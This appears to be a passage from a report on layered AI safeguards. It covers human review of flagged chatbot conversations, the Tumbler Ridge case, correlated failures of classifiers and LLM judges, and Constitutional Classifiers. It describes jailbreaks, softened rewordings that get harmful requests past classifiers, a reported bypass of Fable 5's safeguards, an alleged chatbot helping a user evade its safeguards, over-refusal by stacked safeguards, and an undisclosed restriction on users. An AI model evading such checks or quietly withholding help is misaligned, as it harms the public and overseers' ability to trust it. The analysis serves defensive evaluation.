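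Review delays can grow quickly if flags arrive faster than people can read them. Pistillo and colleagues give the example of an incident that produces 5,000 flags for a team that reads about 50 a week, a backlog that would take 100 weeks to clear. But Anthropic's monitors already produce 100,000 flags a week, and software filters out nearly all of them, so the example holds only if all 5,000 get through the filter. Flags from a single incident would probably also resemble one another, which would let a reviewer deal with many at once. Pistillo and colleagues accept that a company could speed up review in an emergency, but they doubt that this would be enough in a severe one. A company can test whether it could keep up by running a drill with a sudden batch of planted cases.

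### How OpenAI reviews ChatGPT conversations

A company that reviews customers' conversations also has to decide whether to tell someone outside the company, since that may be the most useful action. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes the review process for ChatGPT. Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, scan for signs of misuse. Trained staff then assess a flagged account or conversation alongside the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time.

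The reviewer can dismiss the case, find a breach of policy, or pass it on for a more detailed review. For a serious breach, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately, which may include banning the user's other accounts and trying to stop them from opening new ones. Users can appeal.

Fewer cases go to a deeper investigation, where staff assess the risk using structured criteria, with help from mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* reported that OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

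OpenAI's April description omits all five quantities in the table above and the number of police referrals. It suggests that a person assesses every flag, but the company's later description of Astra's safeguards says that only some high-risk accounts get human review. A buyer who relies on this process should ask which types of harm always go to a person, and how quickly.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

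On 10 February 2026, according to police, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life. Six of the victims, five children and an educational assistant, died at the local secondary school. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had detected and banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without referring her to the police.

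OpenAI has confirmed that it considered a referral. Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports its explanation that the activity did not meet the threshold. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack. EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) describes a letter to Canadian officials in which OpenAI said its automated safeguards had sent the account to human reviewers, who did not identify "credible and imminent planning".

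Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it did not know about this account until after the shooting.

The two accounts show different weaknesses. The first reached human reviewers about eight months before the attack, so neither a gap in coverage nor a delay explains why the police were not told. The banned user returned through the second account, and OpenAI had not connected the new conversations with her. An organisation that treats a ban as the end of a case should therefore also measure how often banned users return.

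Much of the rest is in dispute. Families sued OpenAI in April 2026, and teachers, students and a principal sued on 2 September, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reported. British Columbia sued later that month over the company's failure to notify the authorities, according to Moon's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

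The central allegation is that OpenAI's staff saw the danger and its leaders overruled them. One family's lawsuit, reported by Courthouse News, claims that about a dozen employees saw an imminent risk of serious harm and suggested contacting the police. Complaints covered by OPB allege that an investigations team recommended alerting the RCMP but was overruled by the global affairs team, whose work includes public relations. British Columbia's lawsuit alleges that chief executive Sam Altman was among those who overruled the staff. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, traces that claim to whistleblowers who spoke to the Wall Street Journal.

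A further complaint, filed on 8 December by the educational assistant's husband, alleges that ChatGPT engaged with Van Rootselaar's violent fantasies and helped her evade its safeguards, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit details ChatGPT conversations before Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

OpenAI denies that Altman was involved or that concern for its image or valuation influenced the decision. In a court filing on 6 December, it said that the model had declined more than 1,800 prompts and had urged her to seek professional help in over 500 messages. It added that more than 10,000 messages did not mention the school or any plaintiff. The court has not ruled on whether OpenAI is liable and will hear the company's motion to dismiss on 11 February 2027, according to EconoTimes.

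If the plaintiffs are right, reviewers recognised the threat and the organisation failed to act, so better reviewer training would not have helped. If OpenAI is right, reviewers did not see a danger that met the rule's criteria, and the weakness lay in their judgement, the evidence they had or the rule itself. An organisation can avoid this uncertainty by recording what each reviewer recommended, who made the final decision and why.

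The 1,800 declined prompts also show the limits of refusal as a safeguard. Each refusal may have withheld something dangerous, but none alerted anyone outside the company. Many refusals on one account are a sign that a person should review that account.

### How the referral rule changed

*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by the plaintiffs' law firm Edelson, quotes the earlier policy as requiring "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". After the shooting, OpenAI told Canadian officials that it had made its criteria more flexible. It also planned direct contact with Canadian authorities and was improving its detection of users who return after a ban.

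The April 2026 version still requires an imminent and credible risk. The main change is that OpenAI now accepts that such a risk may exist even if the user never explicitly discusses the target, means and timing of an attack. Under that rule, the absence of any mention of the school would be a weaker reason not to call the police. The published wording is too general to show whether reviewers applying it in June 2025 would have decided differently.

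### Objections to wider review

Privacy is the most obvious objection. *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (Kitson, 2026) describes the debate the shooting prompted about whether AI developers' responsibility to report threats outweighs their duty to protect users' confidentiality. People tell chatbots about their health, their families and their worst thoughts, and some may stop asking for help if they expect a stranger to read what they write.

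OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access to user information, work in secure systems and must keep what they read confidential. These rules limit how far information spreads, but someone still reads the conversation. More accurate flagging can reduce the intrusion more than a confidentiality rule can, because reviewers can find the same number of threats while reading fewer harmless conversations. An organisation can track this intrusion by counting the harmless conversations its staff read for each harmful one they find.

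Wider review could also send the police to people who pose no danger. Suppose a company's reviewers read 100,000 flagged conversations about violence in one year, and ten come from people who would carry out an attack. If the reviewers refer eight of those ten and 1% of the rest to the police, the police receive about 1,000 false reports and eight correct ones. A visit from armed officers can be frightening or dangerous for someone who was only writing a violent story, and officers who investigate false reports have less time for real threats.

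A second, stricter stage of review can greatly reduce the number of false referrals. If it cut them to 0.01% without losing any correct ones, there would be about ten false referrals for the eight correct ones. In practice, a stricter stage will probably miss some real threats, and the choice of threshold depends on which error does more harm. An appeal can reverse a ban but cannot undo a police visit. A company should therefore ask the police what became of each referral and use the answers to estimate how many were justified.

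Finally, wider review exposes more staff to threats, abuse and descriptions of violence, which can harm people who read them every day. Employers can limit the hours each person spends on such material, offer counselling, and have software summarise conversations so that reviewers open the originals only when necessary. But a summary can leave out the sentence that shows a conversation is dangerous. An organisation that uses summaries should include some test conversations it knows are harmful and check whether reviewers open the originals after reading the summaries.

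## Calculating what gets past all the safeguards together

An organisation that has measured its refusals, classifiers and reviewers separately still needs the residual rate, the share of harmful cases that pass every layer. The simplest estimate comes from multiplying the miss rates. If a model answers 10% of harmful requests and a classifier misses 10%, the estimate is that 1% will pass both. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the same argument for defence in depth, which means stacking several safeguards. By this reasoning, ten layers that each fail one time in ten would all fail together once in ten billion times.

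That result requires the failures to be independent, meaning that a miss by one layer doesn't make a miss by the next more likely. Safeguards' failures are often correlated, because a request that looks innocent enough to get past the model tends to get past the classifier too. Multiplying the miss rates then makes the system look safer than it is.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". *CivicShield* (2026), which proposes a seven-layer defence for government chatbots, attempts an answer by multiplying the layers' estimated bypass rates and then correcting for shared causes of failure. It treats the correction as small because the layers come from five different fields, including aviation safety and cryptography. Those different origins give some reason to expect the layers to fail independently,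 but only testing them on the same inputs can show whether they do.

### The formula for two layers

Suppose two layers check the same harmful inputs and miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of them. The share that both miss is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term, *p*₁*p*₂, is the share of inputs that would get past both layers if their failures were unrelated. The correlation *ρ* (rho) is 0 in that case, positive if the layers tend to miss the same inputs, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. The square root converts *ρ* into a share of inputs. Inside it, *p*(1 − *p*) measures how much a layer's results vary between inputs. It is zero for a layer that catches everything or nothing, because that layer's results never vary and so cannot be correlated with the other layer's.

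| Correlation | Both miss, if each misses 10% | Both miss, if each misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 0.31% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 0.51% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

A correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the weaker pair's joint miss rate but multiplies the stronger pair's by 11. An organisation with good layers will therefore underestimate its joint miss rate by a larger factor if it assumes independence.

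Engineers call this problem common-cause failure. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider, explains that even a fairly unlikely common cause can account for most of the joint failures of two good barriers. Suppose each barrier fails on its own 1% of the time, and one time in 1,000 a single fault disables both. They then fail together about 0.11% of the time instead of 0.01%. The setting that turned off both the biological weapons safeguards and the logging for Anthropic's contractors was such a fault.

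A buyer who knows only the separate miss rates of two layers can still set an upper limit on the joint rate, because the cases both layers miss cannot outnumber those the better layer misses. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of error rates of 10% and 5%. The joint rate would be 0.5% if the errors were independent but could be as high as 5%. Until someone has tested the layers together, it is safer to assume that the weaker one adds no protection.

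A tester can also avoid *ρ* altogether:

joint miss rate = first layer's miss rate × share of those misses that the second layer also misses

This is always correct, but it requires a record of what every layer would have done with every test item. If the software skips the classifier whenever the model refuses, its ordinary logs won't contain the full record, so the tester has to run each layer on every item.

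### Two AI judges, or one judge and a list of rules

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, made this comparison for safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before they run, using 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of them dangerous enough to block. One safeguard was a list of 174 rules that looked for patterns in the text of an action. The others were language models acting as judges.

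| Pair | Separate miss rates | Joint rate if independent | Actual joint rate | Worth in independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) | 1.32 |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) | 2.06 |

Both judges missed the same dangerous action nearly five times as often as multiplying their individual miss rates would predict, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43 between their misses. The correlation between the rules' misses and the judge's was close to zero.

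The last column shows how many independent layers would produce the actual joint rate, if each missed as much as the pair's average layer. Yang calculates it as:

*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(*g*)

Here *g* is the geometric mean of the separate miss rates, which for two layers is √(*p*₁*p*₂). For the two judges, *g* is 0.105 and *n* is ln(0.052) / ln(0.105), or about 1.32, so the second judge added about a third of an independent layer. For the rules and the judge, *g* is 0.119 and *n* is 2.06. The excess over 2 means little, because the pair missed seven actions, compared with about eight expected if their misses were independent.

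Using a second judge from a different company helped only a little. Pairs that included a judge from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, were worth 1.31 to 1.43 layers, compared with 1.21 to 1.32 for pairs from a single company. Gorbett and colleagues found something similar when they asked pairs of models to judge whether statements were true. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When the researchers read the models' judgements in another way, that share rose slightly. The joint error rate also depends on each model's own error rate, so a less correlated but less accurate partner may not help.

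A layer's accuracy on its own was also a poor guide to how much it added to the other layers. Extra rules for cloud systems cut the rule list's miss rate by at least a fifth, yet they caught nothing that a group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 86% of dangerous actions when used alone, caught a few that some groups of three judges had missed. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor which dangerous actions its product catches that the buyer's existing safeguards miss.

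Yang's results do not show that a list of rules and a judge are enough. The rules' maintainers had updated them after seeing some of the test actions. The rules missed 53% on a separate set about cloud systems and infrastructure, which they were not written for. When Yang tried risky code from another research team, every layer missed most of it, and the rules and judges were noticeably correlated, though less so than pairs of judges. His tests also included no attacker, and someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. Even on his main data, where he found no sign of correlation between rules and judges, he could not establish that they were independent.

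Part of the overlap between judges probably arose because some actions are hard for any judge to recognise. Yang estimated that this difficulty accounts for 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on how he measured difficulty and counted misses. If difficulty is the main cause, replacing one judge with another will not remove the overlap.

### When a layer passes the case to a person

The judges could also return "review", which sends an action to a person instead of allowing or blocking it. One judge did this for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions. Its miss rate for dangerous actions was 1.4% if those 47 count as caught and 9.8% if they count as missed.

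The choice reversed five of Yang's conclusions, in his count, and each time the generous method favoured the judge that referred the most cases:

- The judge looked like the most accurate of the four instead of an ordinary one.
- Its failures looked much less correlated with those of the other judges.
- It appeared to catch 21 actions that the three other judges had missed, but eight of those were only referrals.
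- The apparent advantage of using a judge from another company was about twice as large.
- Pairs of rules and a judge clearly beat pairs of judges in six of 12 comparisons, instead of all 12.

The right method depends on the people who receive the referrals, and Yang's study had none. If they stop a share *h* of the dangerous actions sent to them, the judge's effective miss rate is:

1.4% + 8.4% × (1 − *h*)

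If reviewers catch harmful outputs at the 13.6% rate of the testers in Anthropic's experiment, the result is 8.7%, close to the result if every referral counted as a miss. If they catch 60%, it falls to 4.8%. An organisation should measure *h* on referred cases specifically. These cases may be harder than average, because the judge was unsure about them, but a warning from the judge may also make reviewers more alert.

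People and machines can have trouble with the same cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the example of breast cancer screening, where lesions that are difficult for radiologists are also difficult for AI. It proposes comparing clinicians' and models' errors case by case, and repeating the comparison after every change to the system.

In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier also blocked, but only six of the 116 (5%) that it missed. The difference is uncertain because the 5% rests on only six catches. Adding the testers would have reduced the miss rate from 11.0% for the classifier alone to 10.4% for both together.

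Multiplying the miss rates would have predicted 9.5%, which is close to the actual figure. The correlation was only about 0.09, but the testers still added little because they caught so few commands of any kind. A layer that is independent of the others may therefore still not be worth having.

### Classifiers that catch what the model already refuses

In many chatbots, the two main layers are the model's refusals and a classifier. The classifier reduces the residual rate only by catching requests that the model would have answered.

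Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested how well classifiers do on those requests. Karne used a language model to reword each of 647 harmful requests from three public benchmarks into blunt, direct and indirect versions, then sent every version to Google's Gemma-4-31B eight times. The model answered at least once for 12 of the blunt requests, 71 of the direct ones and 340 of the indirect ones.

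The model answered 344 requests in a softer wording after refusing the blunt version. Karne had these answers graded against the original requests, in case the softened versions were milder requests that the model was right to answer. For 297 of the 344 (86%), two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful.

Karne then tested seven classifiers, each set to flag 1% of harmless requests. The classifiers were 1.1 to 6.4 times as likely to catch a request that Gemma refused as one it answered. The table shows how the four classifiers that read only the text performed on indirectly worded requests.

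| Classifier | Caught, of requests the model refused | Caught, of requests the model answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% |

The other three classifiers read the model's internal activity instead. They caught about two thirds or slightly more of the refused requests, but fewer than a quarter of the answered ones.

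About 39% of the indirect requests got past both Gemma and Qwen3Guard, a weakness that an ordinary benchmark could fail to reveal at all. Qwen3Guard missed only 1% of the blunt requests, and a buyer who multiplied that rate by the 53% of indirect requests that Gemma answered would expect about 0.5% to pass both. Most of the error comes from combining rates measured on different inputs. Using Qwen3Guard's 60% miss rate on the indirect requests raises the prediction to 32%, which is still too low because the classifier and the model tended to fail on the same requests.

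This appears to happen because both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Karne measured how harmful each request appeared in the internal activity of Gemma and Qwen3Guard, and both readings fell as the wording softened. He then changed Qwen3Guard's internal activity to resemble its response to blunt wording, while leaving the text the same. Qwen3Guard then caught 100% of the answered indirect requests, up from 26%. This is good evidence that bluntness affects the verdict, though he ran the experiment on only one classifier.

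Combining classifiers helped little. Letting either of two classifiers flag a request also combines their false alarms, so Karne adjusted each pair to flag no more than 1% of harmless requests. Of the 344 requests that Gemma answered only in softer wording, the best pair missed 163, while the best single classifier missed 153. All seven together missed 184. Averaging two classifiers' scores beat the best single classifier for only one of the 21 pairs, which missed 133.

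Karne concludes that the classifiers miss the same requests. In 15 of the 21 pairs, both classifiers missed the same request more often than they would have if their errors were independent, but the excess was never more than 23 of the 344 requests. The larger problem was that every classifier detected these requests poorly, and adjusting the classifiers to limit false alarms made them miss more.

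Retraining worked much better. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests in all three wordings, along with harmless requests reworded in the same way. Among harmful requests that were held back from training and that the model answered, the share Qwen3Guard caught rose from 24% to 89%. The harmless rewordings were essential, because a version trained without them caught 98% but also flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording. It had learned to treat indirectness as a sign of danger.

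The retrained classifier flagged 9% of harmless requests that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process, up from 0.4%. A further version reduced this to 5% with almost the same catch rate. The 89% may overstate the catch rate on real traffic, because the same rewriting process produced both the training and the test requests. On 24 sets of harmful requests from other sources, the average catch rate rose less, from 44% to 55%.

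Karne repeated the main comparison with another model, Qwen3-32B, which answered 482 of the indirect requests. Among the indirect requests, three of the four text classifiers again caught refused ones more often than answered ones. The best classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard, caught both about equally often. All the requests were single messages in English, so the gap could be larger or smaller in long conversations or other languages.

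An organisation should therefore score a classifier on the harmful requests that its own model would answer. It can send each test request to the model several times, keep those it answers at least once, and calculate the classifier's catch rate on them. The test requires a large set of requests if the model refuses well. If the model answers 2% of them, finding 100 answered requests takes about 5,000, and the catch rate will still have a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points. The organisation also has to repeat the test when it changes the model, since the new one will answer different requests.

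### Three questions about joint failure

The formula applies to layers that receive the same input. An attacker can tailor the input to each layer, and layers that run one after another can change what the next one receives. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) therefore separate three questions that are easy to confuse. They tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, using 100 harmful requests.

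| Question | Test | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Can an attacker who adapts to each safeguard get the same harmful content past all of them? | Attack each safeguard separately and compare which requests succeed | No pair overlapped measurably more than two attacks on the unprotected model |
| Do two safeguards miss the same input? | Run every safeguard on the same 800 inputs | Four of the seven safeguards changed almost nothing |
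| What gets through the complete system? | Attack all the safeguards together | More than the separate results predicted, wherever the test could detect a difference |

With separate attacks, the safeguards did not fail independently, but the experiment could not show that any two of them shared a weakness of their own. Excluding the strongest safeguard, a classifier, the correlations between pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. But when Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice on the model with no safeguards, the two sets of successes also had a correlation of 0.62. Some harmful content was easier to get out of that model, with or without safeguards. Without the unprotected model as a comparison, a tester could easily have taken the correlations between safeguards as evidence of shared weaknesses.

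The test on shared inputs produced a similarly misleading result. Two safeguards had a correlation of 1 because neither blocked any of the 800 inputs, so both passed on the model's own answer every time. Testers should check that each safeguard has an effect before studying how the safeguards overlap.

The most informative results for the complete system come from the six safeguards without the strong classifier. Attacked one at a time, they let through between 65% and 75% of attacks. Multiplying those six rates predicts that 14% of attacks would get past all six. A better estimate is the share of requests that succeeded against every safeguard separately, which was 47%. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked the six together, 57% succeeded. The best safeguard alone let through 65%, so adding the other five lowered the success rate by only about 7 percentage points.

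The safeguards also blocked more harmless requests together than the separate tests suggested. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60% of a set of harmless requests were refused by at least one of them, but the complete system refused 83%. Some safeguards alter the request or the model's instructions, and the combination led to refusals that none of them had caused alone. An organisation therefore needs to measure both over-refusal and harmful answers on the complete system.

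The miss rate also depended on the kind of attack. The strong classifier let through 3% of one kind of automated attack and 19% of another, even though the second made about one thirtieth as many attempts. A joint miss rate therefore applies only to the attacks tested.

Vicuna's age and size make these percentages a poor guide to current products. A repeat on Llama-2-7b, another model from 2023, had too few successful attacks to compare pairs of safeguards, but it did confirm that separate tests can underestimate how many attacks get through. The six safeguards together let through 6.3% of attacks, while the separate tests predicted 1.3%.

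### A worked example with a million requests a day

In this invented example, a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. The model refuses 90 of those and answers 10. A classifier flags 85 of the 90 refused requests and 5 of the 10 answered ones, or 90% of the harmful requests overall. It also flags 1% of harmless requests, or about 10,000 a day.

Multiplying the model's 10% miss rate by the classifier's 10% predicts that one harmful request a day will get past both. Five actually do, because the classifier misses half of the harmful requests that the model answers. The correlation between their misses is 0.44, about the same as for Yang's two judges.

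If the service only queues flagged cases for review, all ten harmful answers reach users every day. Reviewers read a random 500 of the roughly 10,000 flags and recognise half the harm they see. They therefore open a flagged harmful answer about every four days and recognise one about every eight days, during which users receive 80 harmful answers.

The reviewers' records would look much better, because reviewers would also recognise about two harmful requests a day that the model had refused. A monthly report might list 67 harmful cases found by reviewers, of which only about four had produced a harmful answer. The other 63 could still help the service identify accounts to ban, but they provide almost no evidence of how well review limits the harm from answers.

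Improving the queue would find more harmful answers, and reducing false alarms would help most.

| Change to the queue | Harmful answers that reviewers find |
|---|---|
| None | One every eight days |
| Reviewers read 1,000 flags a day | One every four days |
| Reviewers recognise all the harm they see | One every four days |
| The classifier flags 0.1% of harmless requests and catches as much harm | About one a day |

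None of these changes stops the answer from reaching the user. If flags block answers automatically, five harmful answers a day still pass, a residual rate of 5%. The service also stops about 10,000 harmless requests a day, or 2,000 for every harmful answer it prevents.

The service could instead hold flagged answers until a person releases them. If reviewers read 500 answers a day, about 9,500 harmless requests would still go unanswered. Twenty times as many reviewers could read every flagged answer and release the harmless ones. But if they recognised only half of the harmful answers, they would also release two or three of the five that the classifier had stopped, so seven or eight harmful answers a day would reach users instead of five.

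## Choosing safeguards when refusals are weak

The reviewers in the million-request example could not make up for the harmful requests that the model answered, because they saw too few of the answers and saw them too late. An organisation whose model refuses unreliably therefore needs other safeguards as well. It can compare the candidates by asking four questions:

- Does the safeguard act before the harm happens?
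- Does it fail on different cases from the model?
- Does it work when nobody recognises the request as harmful?
- What does it cost legitimate users?

Suppose the heater retailer finds that its chatbot too often explains how to bypass a safety cut-off. It could add a classifier that checks each answer before the customer sees it, but a question that seems innocent enough to get past the chatbot may get past the classifier too. The retailer could also remove its engineers' service manuals from the documents the chatbot can search. The chatbot then cannot pass on details from the manuals, however the customer words the question. But it may still give a cruder method learned in training, and engineers who used it to look things up in the manuals could no longer do so.

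### Classifiers on requests, answers and internal activity

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives detailed evidence from Anthropic on classifiers for weapons-related requests. The researchers began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the list permitted explanations of high-school chemistry and prohibited help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training wrote requests and answers for each category. The researchers translated and reworded these, added known types of jailbreak, and trained two classifiers on the result. One classifier checks the request, and the other scores the answer as the protected model writes it and cuts it off if the score gets too high, so the user may still see the beginning. When the policy changes, the developer can edit the list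 and generate new training data.

In automated tests with jailbreaks kept out of training, the classifiers raised the share of attempts refused from 14% to over 95%. They also refused an extra 0.38% of claude.ai traffic and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

The team had earlier invited 405 people to attack a prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The prototype refused far more requests than the later version, so a buyer can't assume that one system achieved both results. One attack seemed to succeed, but only because a software error let up to 128 more tokens (words or word fragments) reach the user after the classifier flagged the answer. Testers should therefore attack the installed system as well as the classifier.

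Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's successor. A single classifier now reads the answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless on their own. To save money, a cheap check screens everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to this classifier. The cheap check is a probe, a simple formula applied to the numbers that the model has already computed while writing. For one open model, the team puts the cost of a probe at about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. If the probe's score is high enough to call in the classifier, the system combines the two:

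final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The table compares four versions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got harmful answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| Version | Computing cost, relative to the first row | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
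| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, then a better one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The cost saving is clear, but the gain in resistance to attack is less certain. If the last version had been as weak as the first, 198,000 attempts would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Experts outside the reward programme also found universal jailbreaks for the third version, although this took substantial effort and automated tools.

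The last version refused one request in 2,000 during a month-long trial on live traffic, a small inconvenience to most users. Its parts also seem to fail in fairly different ways. The probe's verdicts agreed less closely with the separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' verdicts did with each other, and combining the probe and classifier worked better than using either alone. But Anthropic trained and tested the system only on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics. As Karne's tests showed, a classifier that reads the model's internal activity still works only if it recognises the harm.

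### Handing risky requests to a weaker model

When a safeguard blocks a harmless request by mistake, the user gets no answer. If a weaker model answers flagged requests instead, the user still gets an answer, though a worse one. False alarms then do less harm, so the developer can flag whole topics, which are easier to recognise than bad intentions.

When Claude Fable 5's classifiers detect a request related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, a less capable Claude model answers and the user is told. The substitute was Opus 4.8 at launch and Opus 5 by August. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to catch some requests that are probably harmless, and that it made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

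Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that flagging in biology is so broad because someone planning an attack could present dangerous work as medical research, which can involve pathogens or toxins. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic parts of snake venom.

The method appears to withhold the capabilities it is meant to. Anthropic found that Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests of hacking skill, while Mythos 5, which lacks those classifiers, scored far higher on tasks such as exploit development. However, if the classifier misses a request, the stronger model answers it, so the safeguard can fail on the same cases as the model's refusals.

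Soon after launch, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. When Anthropic tested less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, many could find the same vulnerabilities. If that is right, the new classifier made ordinary work harder while blocking help that attackers could get elsewhere.

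A fallback also needs to be visible to users, because someone who doesn't know about a restriction may rely on a worse answer and has no reason to report a false alarm. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had restricted Fable 5's help with developing advanced language models without telling users when it did so. The company estimated that this affected 0.03% of traffic. It later apologised and decided to make the restriction visible.

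### Verified access for sensitive uses

Developers can also limit a capability to people or organisations they have checked. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model available to vetted organisations, with separate application routes for security teams and life scientists.

Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for cybersecurity work, has two levels. According to OpenAI, Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some general models for defensive work such as analysing malware. Daybreak Red covers authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems and gives access to specialised models, one of which, GPT-6 Cyber, needs further approval. Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must pass an identity check and sign in with secure methods that include a physical security key, so a stolen password alone is not enough to get in. Approved users still have to switch Daybreak on, and they may not offer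 it to their own customers.

Security firms can use these models on their clients' behalf, so the clients never get direct access. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) says safeguards can include identity checks, agreed limits on what the firm may test, logging, monitoring and human oversight.

Verified access acts before the harm, and it tends to fail on different cases from the model's refusals. Rewording a request may get past a refusal, but it doesn't help someone who has no account. A dishonest employee of an approved firm can misuse the model without rewording anything, and because approved users face weaker refusals than the public does, each mistaken approval matters more. OpenAI's description of Daybreak gives no figures for rejected applications or misuse by approved users, so a buyer cannot calculate a catch rate.

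Restricting access to a model is less effective if the public can reach the same model by another route. Users without approval cannot send anything to GPT-6 Cyber. Fable 5, however, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so anyone who gets past Fable 5's classifiers may reach some of the abilities reserved for Mythos 5 without an identity check.

Developers also need to set up verification before they have to use it. When the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 did not return until July.

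### Removing dangerous material from training data

Developers can find and remove dangerous material in the training data before training begins, because a model can't reproduce from memory what it never learned. This is especially useful for open-weight models, whose refusals and added safeguards are easy to remove.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) is the main test of filtering training data as a safeguard against biological threats. It describes models trained on filtered data, with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The filtering took less than 1% of the total training computation. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by training them further on biothreat-related text. The protection held for up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as protections added after training.

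*DETER* (2026) cites evidence that attackers can substantially reduce the durability reported in earlier studies by choosing better training settings. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use dangerous information included in the prompt. An agent that can search the web might find the missing information itself, so a developer should test a filtered model with the tools it will have when deployed.

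Filtering also removes useful knowledge. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so deleting whole documents can remove too much. It proposes filtering individual tokens instead. Another method concentrates the dangerous knowledge in a small part of the model during training so the developer can remove that part. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that one training run can then produce a full version for trusted users and a version without the dangerous ability for everyone else.

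The heater retailer cannot filter the training data of a model that another company has already trained. It can ask what data the developer removed, and it can control what its own chatbot can look up. Neither step would help much against abuse that requires only ordinary skills, such as writing a threatening letter.

### Limits on volume and account bans

A limit on volume caps how much one account can produce, whether or not anyone recognises the content as harmful. It is useful against harms that depend on repetition. Suppose a fraudster finds one victim for every 5,000 messages. With a limit of 200 messages a day, the fraudster finds one victim every 25 days using one account, but one a day using 25 accounts. The limit therefore needs some check on who can open an account. Volume limits offer no protection when a single output is enough to cause the harm, and they get in the way of customers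 with large but legitimate jobs.

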